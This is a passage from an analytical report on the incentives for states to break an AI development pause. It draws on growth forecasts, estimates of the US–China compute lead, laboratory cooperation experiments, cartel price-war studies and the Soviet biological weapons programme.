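This burden grows in the years before a pause, while companies sign contracts on the assumption that no pause is coming. Once a pause begins, companies would presumably stop signing such contracts, and the burden would shrink as old ones expired or the parties renegotiated them. The burden is therefore a good reason for companies to oppose a pause at the start, but not a reason for governments to break it in the fifth year.

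The evidence from firms that use AI is weaker. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

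Profits can stay flat even when AI is producing a lot, because competition can pass the gains on to customers and firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. If slow reorganisation is the reason, much of the value of today's models is still to come, and firms could continue to gain it during a freeze.

### Growth forecasts and the cost of delay

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to output. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs (2023) expected a 7% rise in world output over a similar period. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic told investors that the research firm IDC's estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 was probably too low. Spread over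 six years, IDC's figure is roughly 3% of last year's world output per year.

All of these figures cover AI as a whole. Acemoglu's estimate, for instance, concerns tasks that AI could already do or soon would, and AI could still do many of them under a freeze. Estimating the value that a pause would forgo requires subtracting what the permitted models could achieve, which the forecasts don't estimate separately.

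Two writers have asked more directly what it is worth to wait. Charles Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, considers in *The AI Dilemma* a technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the growth is worth more than the risk to life. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, that means stopping when:

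*v* = growth rate / annual risk = 10% / 1% = 10

For Americans today, *v* is about 6. It rises with income, because a richer person has more to lose by dying and gets less from another dollar. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years, when people consume about 55 times as much and humanity has had a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), *v* reaches 10 after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57%.

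In Jones's model, the temptation could therefore fall over time. If the AI permitted during a pause makes people richer, the same percentage gain from the next generation of AI is worth less to them relative to their lives. However, the model has a single decision-maker and no rival, and this version counts only consumption. Jones finds that people should accept much greater risks if AI would also lengthen their lives.

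In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult's. If only years of life for people already born count, they should accept even a 97% risk of extinction over never building superintelligence.

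Delay is a different choice, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. In a simplified calculation with Bostrom's figures, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay reduces people's average chance of benefiting by 2.5% of that, or two percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile as long as research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than two points a year. When the risk has fallen from 20% to 5%, the threshold rises only to about 2.4 points.

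Even when a calculation gives great weight to the lives lost by waiting, the harm from each year of delay stays nearly constant. A long pause becomes less attractive mainly because safety research eventually brings smaller gains. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Giving weight to future generations would favour more caution, since extinction would prevent all of their lives while a delay would prevent very few.

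Both calculations concern humanity's choice between waiting and going ahead, not one state's gain from breaking out alone.

### Military value

The military value of an AI lead is the value most relevant to a government tempted to defect, and it is also the least documented. No official estimate of what a given lead would be worth in a conflict appears to be public. Budgets are weak evidence because they measure what a government spends. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The same article describes how AI and defence companies used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and resist regulation. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. It argues for the first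 without measuring what the lead would be worth, and it would profit from the chip controls it recommends.

Hacking is the best-measured military use of AI because testers can give successive models the same kinds of task and count the successes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. Attackers already use these capabilities. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets, with a few successful intrusions.

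The size of the American lead in this field is less clear. The Chinese company Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that nobody has verified the result and that it is only one measure. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

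The value of a lead does not double every five months just because the capability does. Noahpinion argues that cyberwarfare will matter less if AI helps defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But if the better model can break into any system that a weaker model defends, the balance of power could shift decisively. The test scores are compatible with both outcomes. In the second case, Noahpinion adds, the victim might have no good reply, since it could hardly launch nuclear missiles in response to erased bank accounts.

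In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that such an advantage would be limited. He doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or fully shield itself from retaliation. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. Even a state with overwhelming economic and conventional military superiority couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, AI could bring large gains in espionage, sabotage and coercion, but a decisive advantage over another nuclear power would be hard to get.

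Fearon expects the greater threat to come from individuals and small groups that could use AI to build biological or chemical weapons. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, also expects AI to make such weapons easier to build. Both states would suffer from this, so part of AI's growing military importance increases the danger they share and gives neither an advantage. Karl Mueller stresses in the collection that perceptions matter too. One alarming demonstration could therefore convince a government that AI's military value was rising quickly, whatever the tests showed.

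### What a slowdown would cost against a rival

Since military advantage is relative, a government may care more about the lead it would lose by slowing down than about the lost revenue. Two analyses from late 2026 estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose if it slowed down and China didn't, which is the worst case for a party that complies.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to run its AI research below full speed while continuing to sell and use AI. Its research lead is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, Parrack estimates that the American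 laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By the same estimate, it could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or sales.

The American advantage in deployment could grow even if the research lead disappeared. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, and China puts half of its unit into research. If the United States matched that half unit, it would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each matched it, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace could avoid some of the failed training runs and forced pauses that delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and would give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

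ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that China was 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The estimate relies partly on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones. (Parrack's ratio of nine compares the two countries as a whole.) The past relationship between computing power and capabilities suggests that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

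ChinaTalk calls the wider phenomenon drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. A follower can learn which methods work without paying for the failures, and can buy specialised training data months later for a fraction of the original price. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release.

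If the leader slows down, the follower soon has less to copy, so it slows down too. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to close it if American development halted, much as the follower does in Gan's model. Scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the two numbers measure different gaps. The usual gap is the time since the leader first had the follower's current capability. How much the leader loses by halting depends on the forward gap, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level.

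How much of the lead survives a partial slowdown depends on how drafting works. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling counts equally, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies this to a lasting cut in American research computing. Its figures extend the Institute's estimate and appear in neither analysis.

| Share of research computing kept | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half of it | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
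|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

ChinaTalk's argument is closer to the third column, because a follower can recover less when it has less ground to make up. But even in that column, a deeper cut such as the AI Futures Project's allocation of 5% for capability research could use up most of the lead. The group itself expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so unless China regulates too.

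Delaying the release of finished models might forgo less value. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between the best American and Chinese models might hardly change. However, the American companies would continue development internally, so the delay would not restrain capability.

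Parrack discusses the possibility that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the Chinese laboratory in the 3.5-to-1 comparison has less than about 29% of its country's total, pooling all of it there would give that laboratory more than its American counterpart has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise holds that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, and perhaps several times that many, but it expects a single leading model to need millions by 2030, when concentration would help less.

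The benefit of drafting may also have shrunk already. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that reduction lasts, a slowdown would deprive China of less than the older figures imply, though China should also fall further behind before any slowdown. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will hold, especially for coding, where a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese companies have concentrated on coding, which is also the most useful skill for automating AI research.

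Estimates of the gap vary. The British government's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025, according to NDTV (2026). The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* says 2 to 3 months but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. ChinaTalk estimates that public release dates understate the American lead by about two months because American companies keep their best models internal for longer.

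A larger lead might not reassure Washington. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that people there keep finding other Chinese advantages to worry about. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but during a slowdown it would still lack the advanced chips to turn more of that power into computing. If the lead Washington considers safe is always larger than the one it has, it will keep seeing restraint as a large sacrifice even when the measured value forgone falls.

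### Who would forgo more as a pause went on

The commercial loss from a pause would fall mainly on the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. American companies therefore have more to gain from ending a pause, and more borrowed money at risk while it lasts. The Chinese government has less commercial income at stake. Sales lost by American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk.

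For governments, falling costs support premise 1 better than rising revenue does. If training methods kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the same chips could do about 23 times as much after three years, and a state might gain more by breaking out then than on the first day of a pause. But that rate comes from years of unrestricted research, and nobody has data on how much a pause would slow it.

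The revenue figures and Parrack's estimate both suggest that the value forgone through restraint rises faster for the United States than for China. Parrack expects computing power to turn into research speed more readily as AI takes over research. The United States would then gain more from a breakout each year, while China would have less to copy and would depend more on its own chips. If the forgone value does rise this way, the incentive to leave an agreement would grow faster for the United States, the stronger party, although much of the American debate is about whether China would cheat.

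## Laboratory experiments on cooperation when the stakes change

In models of repeated games, a party is more tempted to defect when the current payoff is larger, and has more reason to keep cooperating when future payoffs are larger. Nobody can vary the stakes of a real AI agreement to see which effect is stronger, but experimenters can vary them in games played for money. The sums in these games are small, and most of the players are students.

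### Starting small

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 University of Wisconsin undergraduates play 20 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. Each round consisted of two prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, a player could keep *x* points or give the partner 3*x*. Two players who both gave earned 3*x* each, two who both kept earned *x* each, and a player who kept while the other gave earned 4*x*. The temptation to keep was therefore *x*, so it grew in proportion to the stakes.

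The values of *x* in the two stages always added up to 10, and a computer chose the split at random. The table gives the results for some of the splits. A pair's joint earnings could range from 20 points, if both always kept, to 60, if both always gave.

| Share of the stakes in the second stage | Cooperation in the first stage | Cooperation in the second stage | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
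| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 80% | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

In a stage that carried 40% of the stakes, 55% of players cooperated if a larger stage was still to come, but only 22% did if the game was about to end. The payoffs were the same in both cases.

Players also cooperated more when little was at stake, as people who doubt long pauses would expect. In the second stage, 38% cooperated when it carried a tenth of the stakes and 8% when it carried nine-tenths. Most of that fall occurred before the second stage's share reached half. As its share rose from 50% to 80%, second-stage cooperation hardly changed, while first-stage cooperation rose from 42% to 76%.

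Andreoni and Samuelson explain this by supposing that many people like to cooperate if they think their partner probably will too, and that people differ in how sure they need to be. A small first stage lets such a person cooperate while risking little. If the partner also cooperates, that suggests the partner is trustworthy and makes cooperating in the larger stage look safer.

Less trustworthy players also cooperate in the first stage, because they want their partner to cooperate in the second. More of them do this as the second stage becomes worth more, so a player can learn less from a partner's early cooperation. When the second stage carried 90% of the stakes, most players cooperated in the first stage and almost none did in the second. Joint earnings were highest when the second stage was worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as the first.

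Even then, cooperation seldom lasted. In games where both stages carried some of the stakes, both partners cooperated in the first stage 232 times. In the second stage, both cooperated again in only 26 of those games, one defected in 79, and both defected in 127.

Players in this experiment cooperated more at the start when they expected the stakes to grow, contrary to a simple reading of the rising-cost argument, and moderate growth raised their total earnings. Cooperation was rare in the second stage, when the players had no future dealings to protect. The results therefore give some support to an agreement that starts with modest limits, provided that its parties expect to go on dealing with each other. They also suggest that governments learn little from a first step that requires very little of them, since a state that planned to break a more demanding agreement later would still have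 had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

Who chooses the division also seems to matter. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, repeated the game with 44 students who proposed divisions themselves. The computer picked one of the two partners' proposals at random. The share of players who proposed to start small rose from an average of 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six. In a separate session of 40 rounds with 22 students, it rose from 45% to 64%.

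Over the last ten rounds, pairs with a chosen division earned about 10% more than pairs with a random one. Part of the gain came from learning to pick better divisions. But even when the second stage carried 40–60% of the stakes, pairs earned about 19% more if a player had proposed the division than if the computer had drawn it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players signal an intention to cooperate by proposing a balanced division. In the later rounds, players who could tell that their partner had also made a balanced proposal were more likely to cooperate. The evidence for signaling is weak, however, because the effect did not appear over all 20 rounds and players who propose balanced divisions may simply be more cooperative.

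*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also tested whether cooperation becomes a habit. Players who had cooperated in both stages with one partner were more likely to do so with the next, but the estimates were too noisy to separate the effect of habit from that of character.

### Defecting in a boom

*The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (Rojas, 2012) tests more directly whether people defect when today's payoff is unusually high. Its laboratory experiments implement Rotemberg and Saloner's model of price wars during booms. Collusion fell sharply when players knew demand was about to be unusually high, and it recovered afterwards.

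*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an early version of the work by Rojas, describes an experiment in which 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst played in fixed pairs as two competing firms. Each firm chose between low output, which amounted to collusion, and high output. Before the game, each player could send the other player one message from a menu, such as a proposal that both collude in every round. The game lasted at least 30 rounds and then ended at random. On average, demand was high in 20% of rounds, medium in 60% and low in 20%.

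In one treatment, players knew the level of demand before choosing and could work out afterwards what their rival had done. Rojas ran this treatment with two sets of payoffs. In the first, the temptation in a boom was 17 and the expected loss from ending collusion was about 16, so a self-interested player should have defected in booms and colluded otherwise. In the second, the temptation in a boom was 12 and the expected loss was about 22, so collusion could in theory survive. The table, from Rojas, shows how often both firms colluded.

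| Demand | Theory predicts defection in booms | Collusion can survive booms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 59% | 77% |
| Medium | 56% | 73% |
| High | 43% | 67% |

Payoffs were about 12 times as large in a boom as in a slump. Collusion was 16 percentage points lower in booms than in slumps with the first set of payoffs, where theory predicts a collapse. It was also 10 points lower with the second set, where patient players have no reason to defect in theory. High stakes therefore seem to have tempted some players for reasons outside the model. But both firms colluded in 43% of the rounds in which each had a reason to cheat.

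After a boom, most pairs' cooperation also returned to about its previous level in the next round, although it drifted down over the session as a whole. That recovery may not carry over to AI, because a player who cheated in one round of the experiment had no advantage in the next, while a state that breaks an agreement keeps the stronger model. Rojas's booms also came and went at random, so they resemble a temporary jump in the stakes rather than the steady growth that premise 1 describes.

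The temptation matters even in games played only once. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four such games that differed only in C, the amount each player earned if both cooperated. The temptation therefore shrank as C rose. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, although a player who cared only about money would have defected in all four games. Players also expected more cooperation from others when C was higher, and they were roughly right.

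### Fast responses and poor information

A defector gains less if the other party can respond quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, let pairs switch freely between cooperating and defecting during a 60-second game, while their earnings built up continuously. In most cases the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When the experimenters divided the minute into eight steps, so that a defector could gain for several seconds before the other player responded, players cooperated less than half as much. In games with a single choice, cooperation almost disappeared.

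This fits Gan's emphasis on the response window. The gap between 90% and almost nothing is far larger than the difference between boom and slump in Rojas's experiment, but the games were too different to compare directly.

Fast responses help less when players can't see clearly what the other side did. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) reports an experiment in which firms saw only a noisy price and had to infer from it whether their rival had cheated. Being able to react quickly no longer helped them collude. Quick reactions limit a cheater's gains, but they can also lead a firm to retaliate on too little evidence against a rival that has done nothing wrong. A government that restarts its AI programme at the first suspicious reading from a data centre runs the same risk.

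Rojas's early results also suggest that monitoring matters a great deal. When players couldn't foresee demand, both firms colluded 59% of the time under the first set of payoffs if they could identify cheating afterwards, and 31% if they couldn't. Under the second set, the figures were 71% and 41%. The published article makes a more cautious claim about monitoring and concludes that advance information about demand may help collusion more, especially once players are experienced.

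### A shared loss beyond a threshold

None of these games includes a catastrophe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) came closer in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, where groups of ten students had to contribute enough in total to avoid a large loss for everyone. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the required total, but they nearly always failed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

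Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster can remove the incentive to cooperate. Suppose that each unit of restraint reduces a party's payoff by 1 and that a disaster would reduce it by 15. If the group's total restraint exactly meets a known threshold, a party that withholds one unit gains 1 and loses 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 units, withholding one unit raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The expected loss is then 0.15, which is less than the gain of 1, so the party withholds the unit, and the others have the same reason to.

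When the threshold is known, restraint can also withstand a larger rise in its cost. In this example, the cost of a unit of restraint could rise almost fifteenfold before withholding it became the better choice, whereas with the uncertain threshold withholding is better from the start. Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, so an AI agreement looks more like the uncertain case. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds could make restraint easier to sustain, even if it found the danger to be no greater than people had thought.

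### How well theory predicts behaviour

Cooperation in repeated games is usually harder to achieve than the basic theoretical condition implies. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, players learned to cooperate only when the reward for cooperating and the importance of the future were both high enough, and the level needed was above the theoretical minimum. One possible reason is that players doubted whether their partners would cooperate.

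Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that doubt in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Their participants played against a computer and knew it followed a grim trigger strategy, so a single defection would end its cooperation for good. After each round, the game continued with a known probability, which served as the discount factor. A player could earn the most by always cooperating if that probability was above 50% and by always defecting if it was below.

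Two groups of university students and one group of online workers took part. In each group, only 1–3% of participants followed the best strategy throughout, and 3–8% followed it at least 95% of the time. Even so, participants cooperated more when another round was more likely, as theory predicts. Between 10% and 26% cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 10%, and about three-quarters did when it was 70%.

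Participants commonly made two kinds of mistake. Between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after they had already triggered permanent punishment, which could only cost them money. A substantial minority began by cooperating and then defected because they guessed that the game was about to end, although the chance of it ending was the same after every round. This guessing became more common with experience. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test made fewer mistakes of the first kind, but there were signs that they tried to guess when the game would end more often.

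In theory, an uncertain end date does much less harm to an agreement than a fixed one. The guessing in these experiments suggests that uncertainty may protect an AI agreement less than the theory implies, because a government might trust its own forecast of when the agreement will collapse. The results are also a reason not to treat the models' thresholds as precise breaking points. If the temptation to defect slowly grows larger than the expected loss from defecting, some governments would probably defect before the two are equal, and others would keep complying afterward.

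### From students to states

The sums in these experiments were tiny. The temptation payoff of 17 in Rojas's booms was worth $1.70. Andreoni and Samuelson paid two cents a point in some sessions and six in others and found no significant difference in behaviour. But tripling a very small payment cannot show how a government would react to a chance of decisive advantage. Researchers also cannot expose participants to a real catastrophe, so they use a loss of a few euros instead.

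States also differ from students in ways that could help or harm cooperation. A government has analysts to work out its best strategy and usually deals with the same rivals for decades, while Andreoni and Samuelson's players met each partner once. But a government's leaders may lose office before the benefits of restraint arrive, and its agencies may disagree about what to do. Players in most of these games also knew every payoff exactly, whereas two governments would each have to estimate the value of a breakout, the danger of a race and the other's estimates of both.

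The differences between treatments are therefore more useful than the levels of cooperation. In Rojas's experiment, 43% of pairs colluded in a boom, but this is weak evidence of how many AI agreements would survive one. The fall from 59% to 43% better supports the claim that a sudden rise in today's payoff weakens cooperation, because the same players faced the same rivals and only the stakes had changed. Andreoni and Samuelson's results are evidence against extending that claim to every rise in the stakes, since their players' first-stage cooperation was highest when they expected the largest increase.

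## Cartels and treaties whose stakes rose

Firms in a cartel have far more money at stake than students in a laboratory experiment, and they often deal with each other for years. Economists can measure prices and demand in many of these markets, so cartels provide a better test of whether parties defect when the stakes rise than treaties do.

### Price wars in booms

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a cartel has to lower its price in a boom to stop its members from cheating. They looked for this pattern in several American industries. Their most detailed case is the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Ships on the Great Lakes were cheaper, but ice stopped them for months each year. Demand for rail transport was high when the ice stayed late or the harvest was large.

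| Year | Departure from the agreed rates (index) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December | Grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 50 | 105 |

The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for the same length of time in 1883 and 1884, but the 1883 harvest was 12% smaller and the cartel held that year. This fits the theory, but seven years is a very small sample, and the 1881 price war coincided with the smallest harvest of the period. If either a long freeze or a good harvest can count as high demand, the theory is hard to refute.

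The evidence on cars is thinner because it covers only one boom. American car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the next year. Rotemberg and Saloner cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who found that car prices looked competitive in 1955 and collusive in 1954 and 1956. This fits the theory, since the economy was booming in 1955 and sluggish in the other two years.

In a longer series, annual cement data for 1947–81, Rotemberg and Saloner found that each extra percentage point of growth in national output went with a real cement price about 0.4–0.9% lower. This conflicts with economists' earlier view that cement producers' collusion broke down in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner admit that the result could reflect something they left out, such as changes in the industry's capacity.

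Even if all three cases support the theory, they show that the agreements' terms loosened when the temptation to defect rose, not necessarily that members cheated.

### Later tests

*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* (Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, 1986) examined 312 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1981. It focused on 57 that were dominated by a few firms and sold mostly to other businesses, especially the 39 of these with above-average profit margins, where collusion seemed most likely. A switch from monopoly pricing to ordinary competition among a few firms could cut prices in such an industry by about 40%. Yet in only two of the 39 did prices ever fall by more than 20% relative to manufacturing prices in general. The study therefore found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although annual data would miss short ones.

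Domowitz and colleagues did find a weaker version of the predicted pattern. When manufacturers' use of their capacity rose by 10 percentage points, price growth slowed by about 1.3 points in the high-margin industries. Price growth rose by about 1 point in similar industries with low margins, though that estimate is imprecise. They do not consider these movements large, and they suspect that high-margin industries are simply slow to change prices. They also had no direct evidence that any industry was colluding.

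The railroad cartel avoids that last problem because its members colluded openly. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether it had switched between collusive and competitive pricing. He was interested in a rival theory of price wars, developed with Edward Green, in which firms cannot see the prices their competitors really charge. When a firm's sales drop unexpectedly, it can't tell whether demand has fallen or a competitor has cheated, so the firms compete for a while to keep cheating unprofitable. The theory therefore predicts that price wars follow unexpected drops in sales rather than visible booms.

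In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), Ellison tested the two theories against each other and found some support for Green and Porter's. He let the chance of a price war depend on whether one was already under way and on events that might have made the railroads suspicious. According to his lecture slides on the study, *Dynamic Competition*, price wars were more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the traffic and after demand had been unexpectedly low. Both results were only marginally significant, and the resulting threat of a price war looked too weak to deter cheating. He found little evidence that price wars were more frequent or markups lower when demand was high.

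More detailed data on demand partly changed that picture. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared grain prices in Chicago and New York, for immediate and later delivery, to work out what traders had expected each week. They found that the railroads' markups followed the foreseeable demand cycle as Haltiwanger and Harrington's model predicts, with expected future demand affecting current prices. The cartel became unstable after unexpected changes in New York grain prices.

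Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, studied the weeks before the ice melted, when the railroads knew they would soon lose traffic to the ships. In their model, a cartel that foresees a large and lasting fall in demand can't maintain the most profitable price until the fall arrives. They found that the number of weeks left until the lakes opened helped to explain when the railroads cut their official rate, as did the entry of new railroads and unexpected changes in demand.

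These studies depend on knowing when the cartel was working, and the historical sources disagree. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, newspaper reports suggest it was stable in 203 of 328 weeks, while figures from a report to the US Senate suggest 251. For 1885, the year of the worst price war, the two sources give 12 and 24 stable weeks. They agree on which years were bad, but testing a theory about what triggered a price war requires knowing the week it started.

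Petrol stations offer a test with many more observations. In *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Borenstein and Shepard (1996) analysed prices and sales in 43 American cities over 72 months. At a given level of current demand and cost, margins were higher when demand was likely to rise the next month. In an earlier version (1993) covering 59 cities, they estimated that a 10% increase in expected demand raised current margins by about 3.7%, while a 10% increase in next month's wholesale price lowered them by about the same amount. Both results are consistent with stations undercutting each other less when they have more future profit to protect. However, nobody had shown that the stations had agreed on prices, and the study measures how much collusion they might sustain, not when it collapses.

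*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews research on how actual cartels broke down. In most of the large samples it covers, cartels lasted about four to eight years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. Cheating sometimes destroyed cartels, but new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement destroyed them more often. In some industries, firms formed one cartel after another, and the later ones lasted longer because the firms had learned how to run them. If the temptation to cheat grows as an agreement ages, it is hard to explain why many cartels collapsed so early and why later ones lasted longer.

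Growth in demand had mixed effects on cartels. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that foreseeable business cycles seldom break up well-run cartels, but that rapid growth and unexpected changes do. One study in their review found that legal Japanese export cartels had shorter lives when demand grew faster. In another, George Symeonidis found that firms were most likely to collude in markets with moderate growth. He explained that growth makes future profits more valuable, but very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new firms. A third found that American export cartels tended to end during downturns their members could have foreseen. Many of these samples come from court cases, so they may leave out the cartels that were best at hiding.

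On balance, the evidence does not suggest that temporary jumps in the stakes are the main cause of defection. Cartels seem to lower their prices a little in booms, and the best-studied one broke down mostly after surprises. The studies of petrol stations and railroads suggest that expected growth helps firms keep prices up. When growth does harm a cartel, the most likely reasons are that it brings in outsiders and makes the old terms obsolete, rather than that members find cheating irresistible.

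### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 its leaders approved a network of supposedly civilian institutes, run by Biopreparat, that used work on vaccines and medicines to hide weapons research. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

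The banned weapons seemed to be growing more valuable at just that time. American scientists first spliced genes from different organisms in 1972 and 1973. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the military and then the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas date its second generation from about 1972. Its scientists tried, among other things, to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

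Genetic engineering was therefore probably a real motive for the expansion, but its importance is uncertain because much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, and the most important government papers remain closed. Ovchinnikov and his colleagues also had a reason to exaggerate the military promise of their field. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it with Stalin's support, and military money could help it catch up.

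If the technology had not advanced, the Soviet Union would probably still have broken the convention, but on a smaller scale. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and its older military laboratories continued this work after 1972. In 1979 anthrax from one of these laboratories, in Sverdlovsk, killed more than 60 people. The Soviet military could produce anthrax without genetic engineering.

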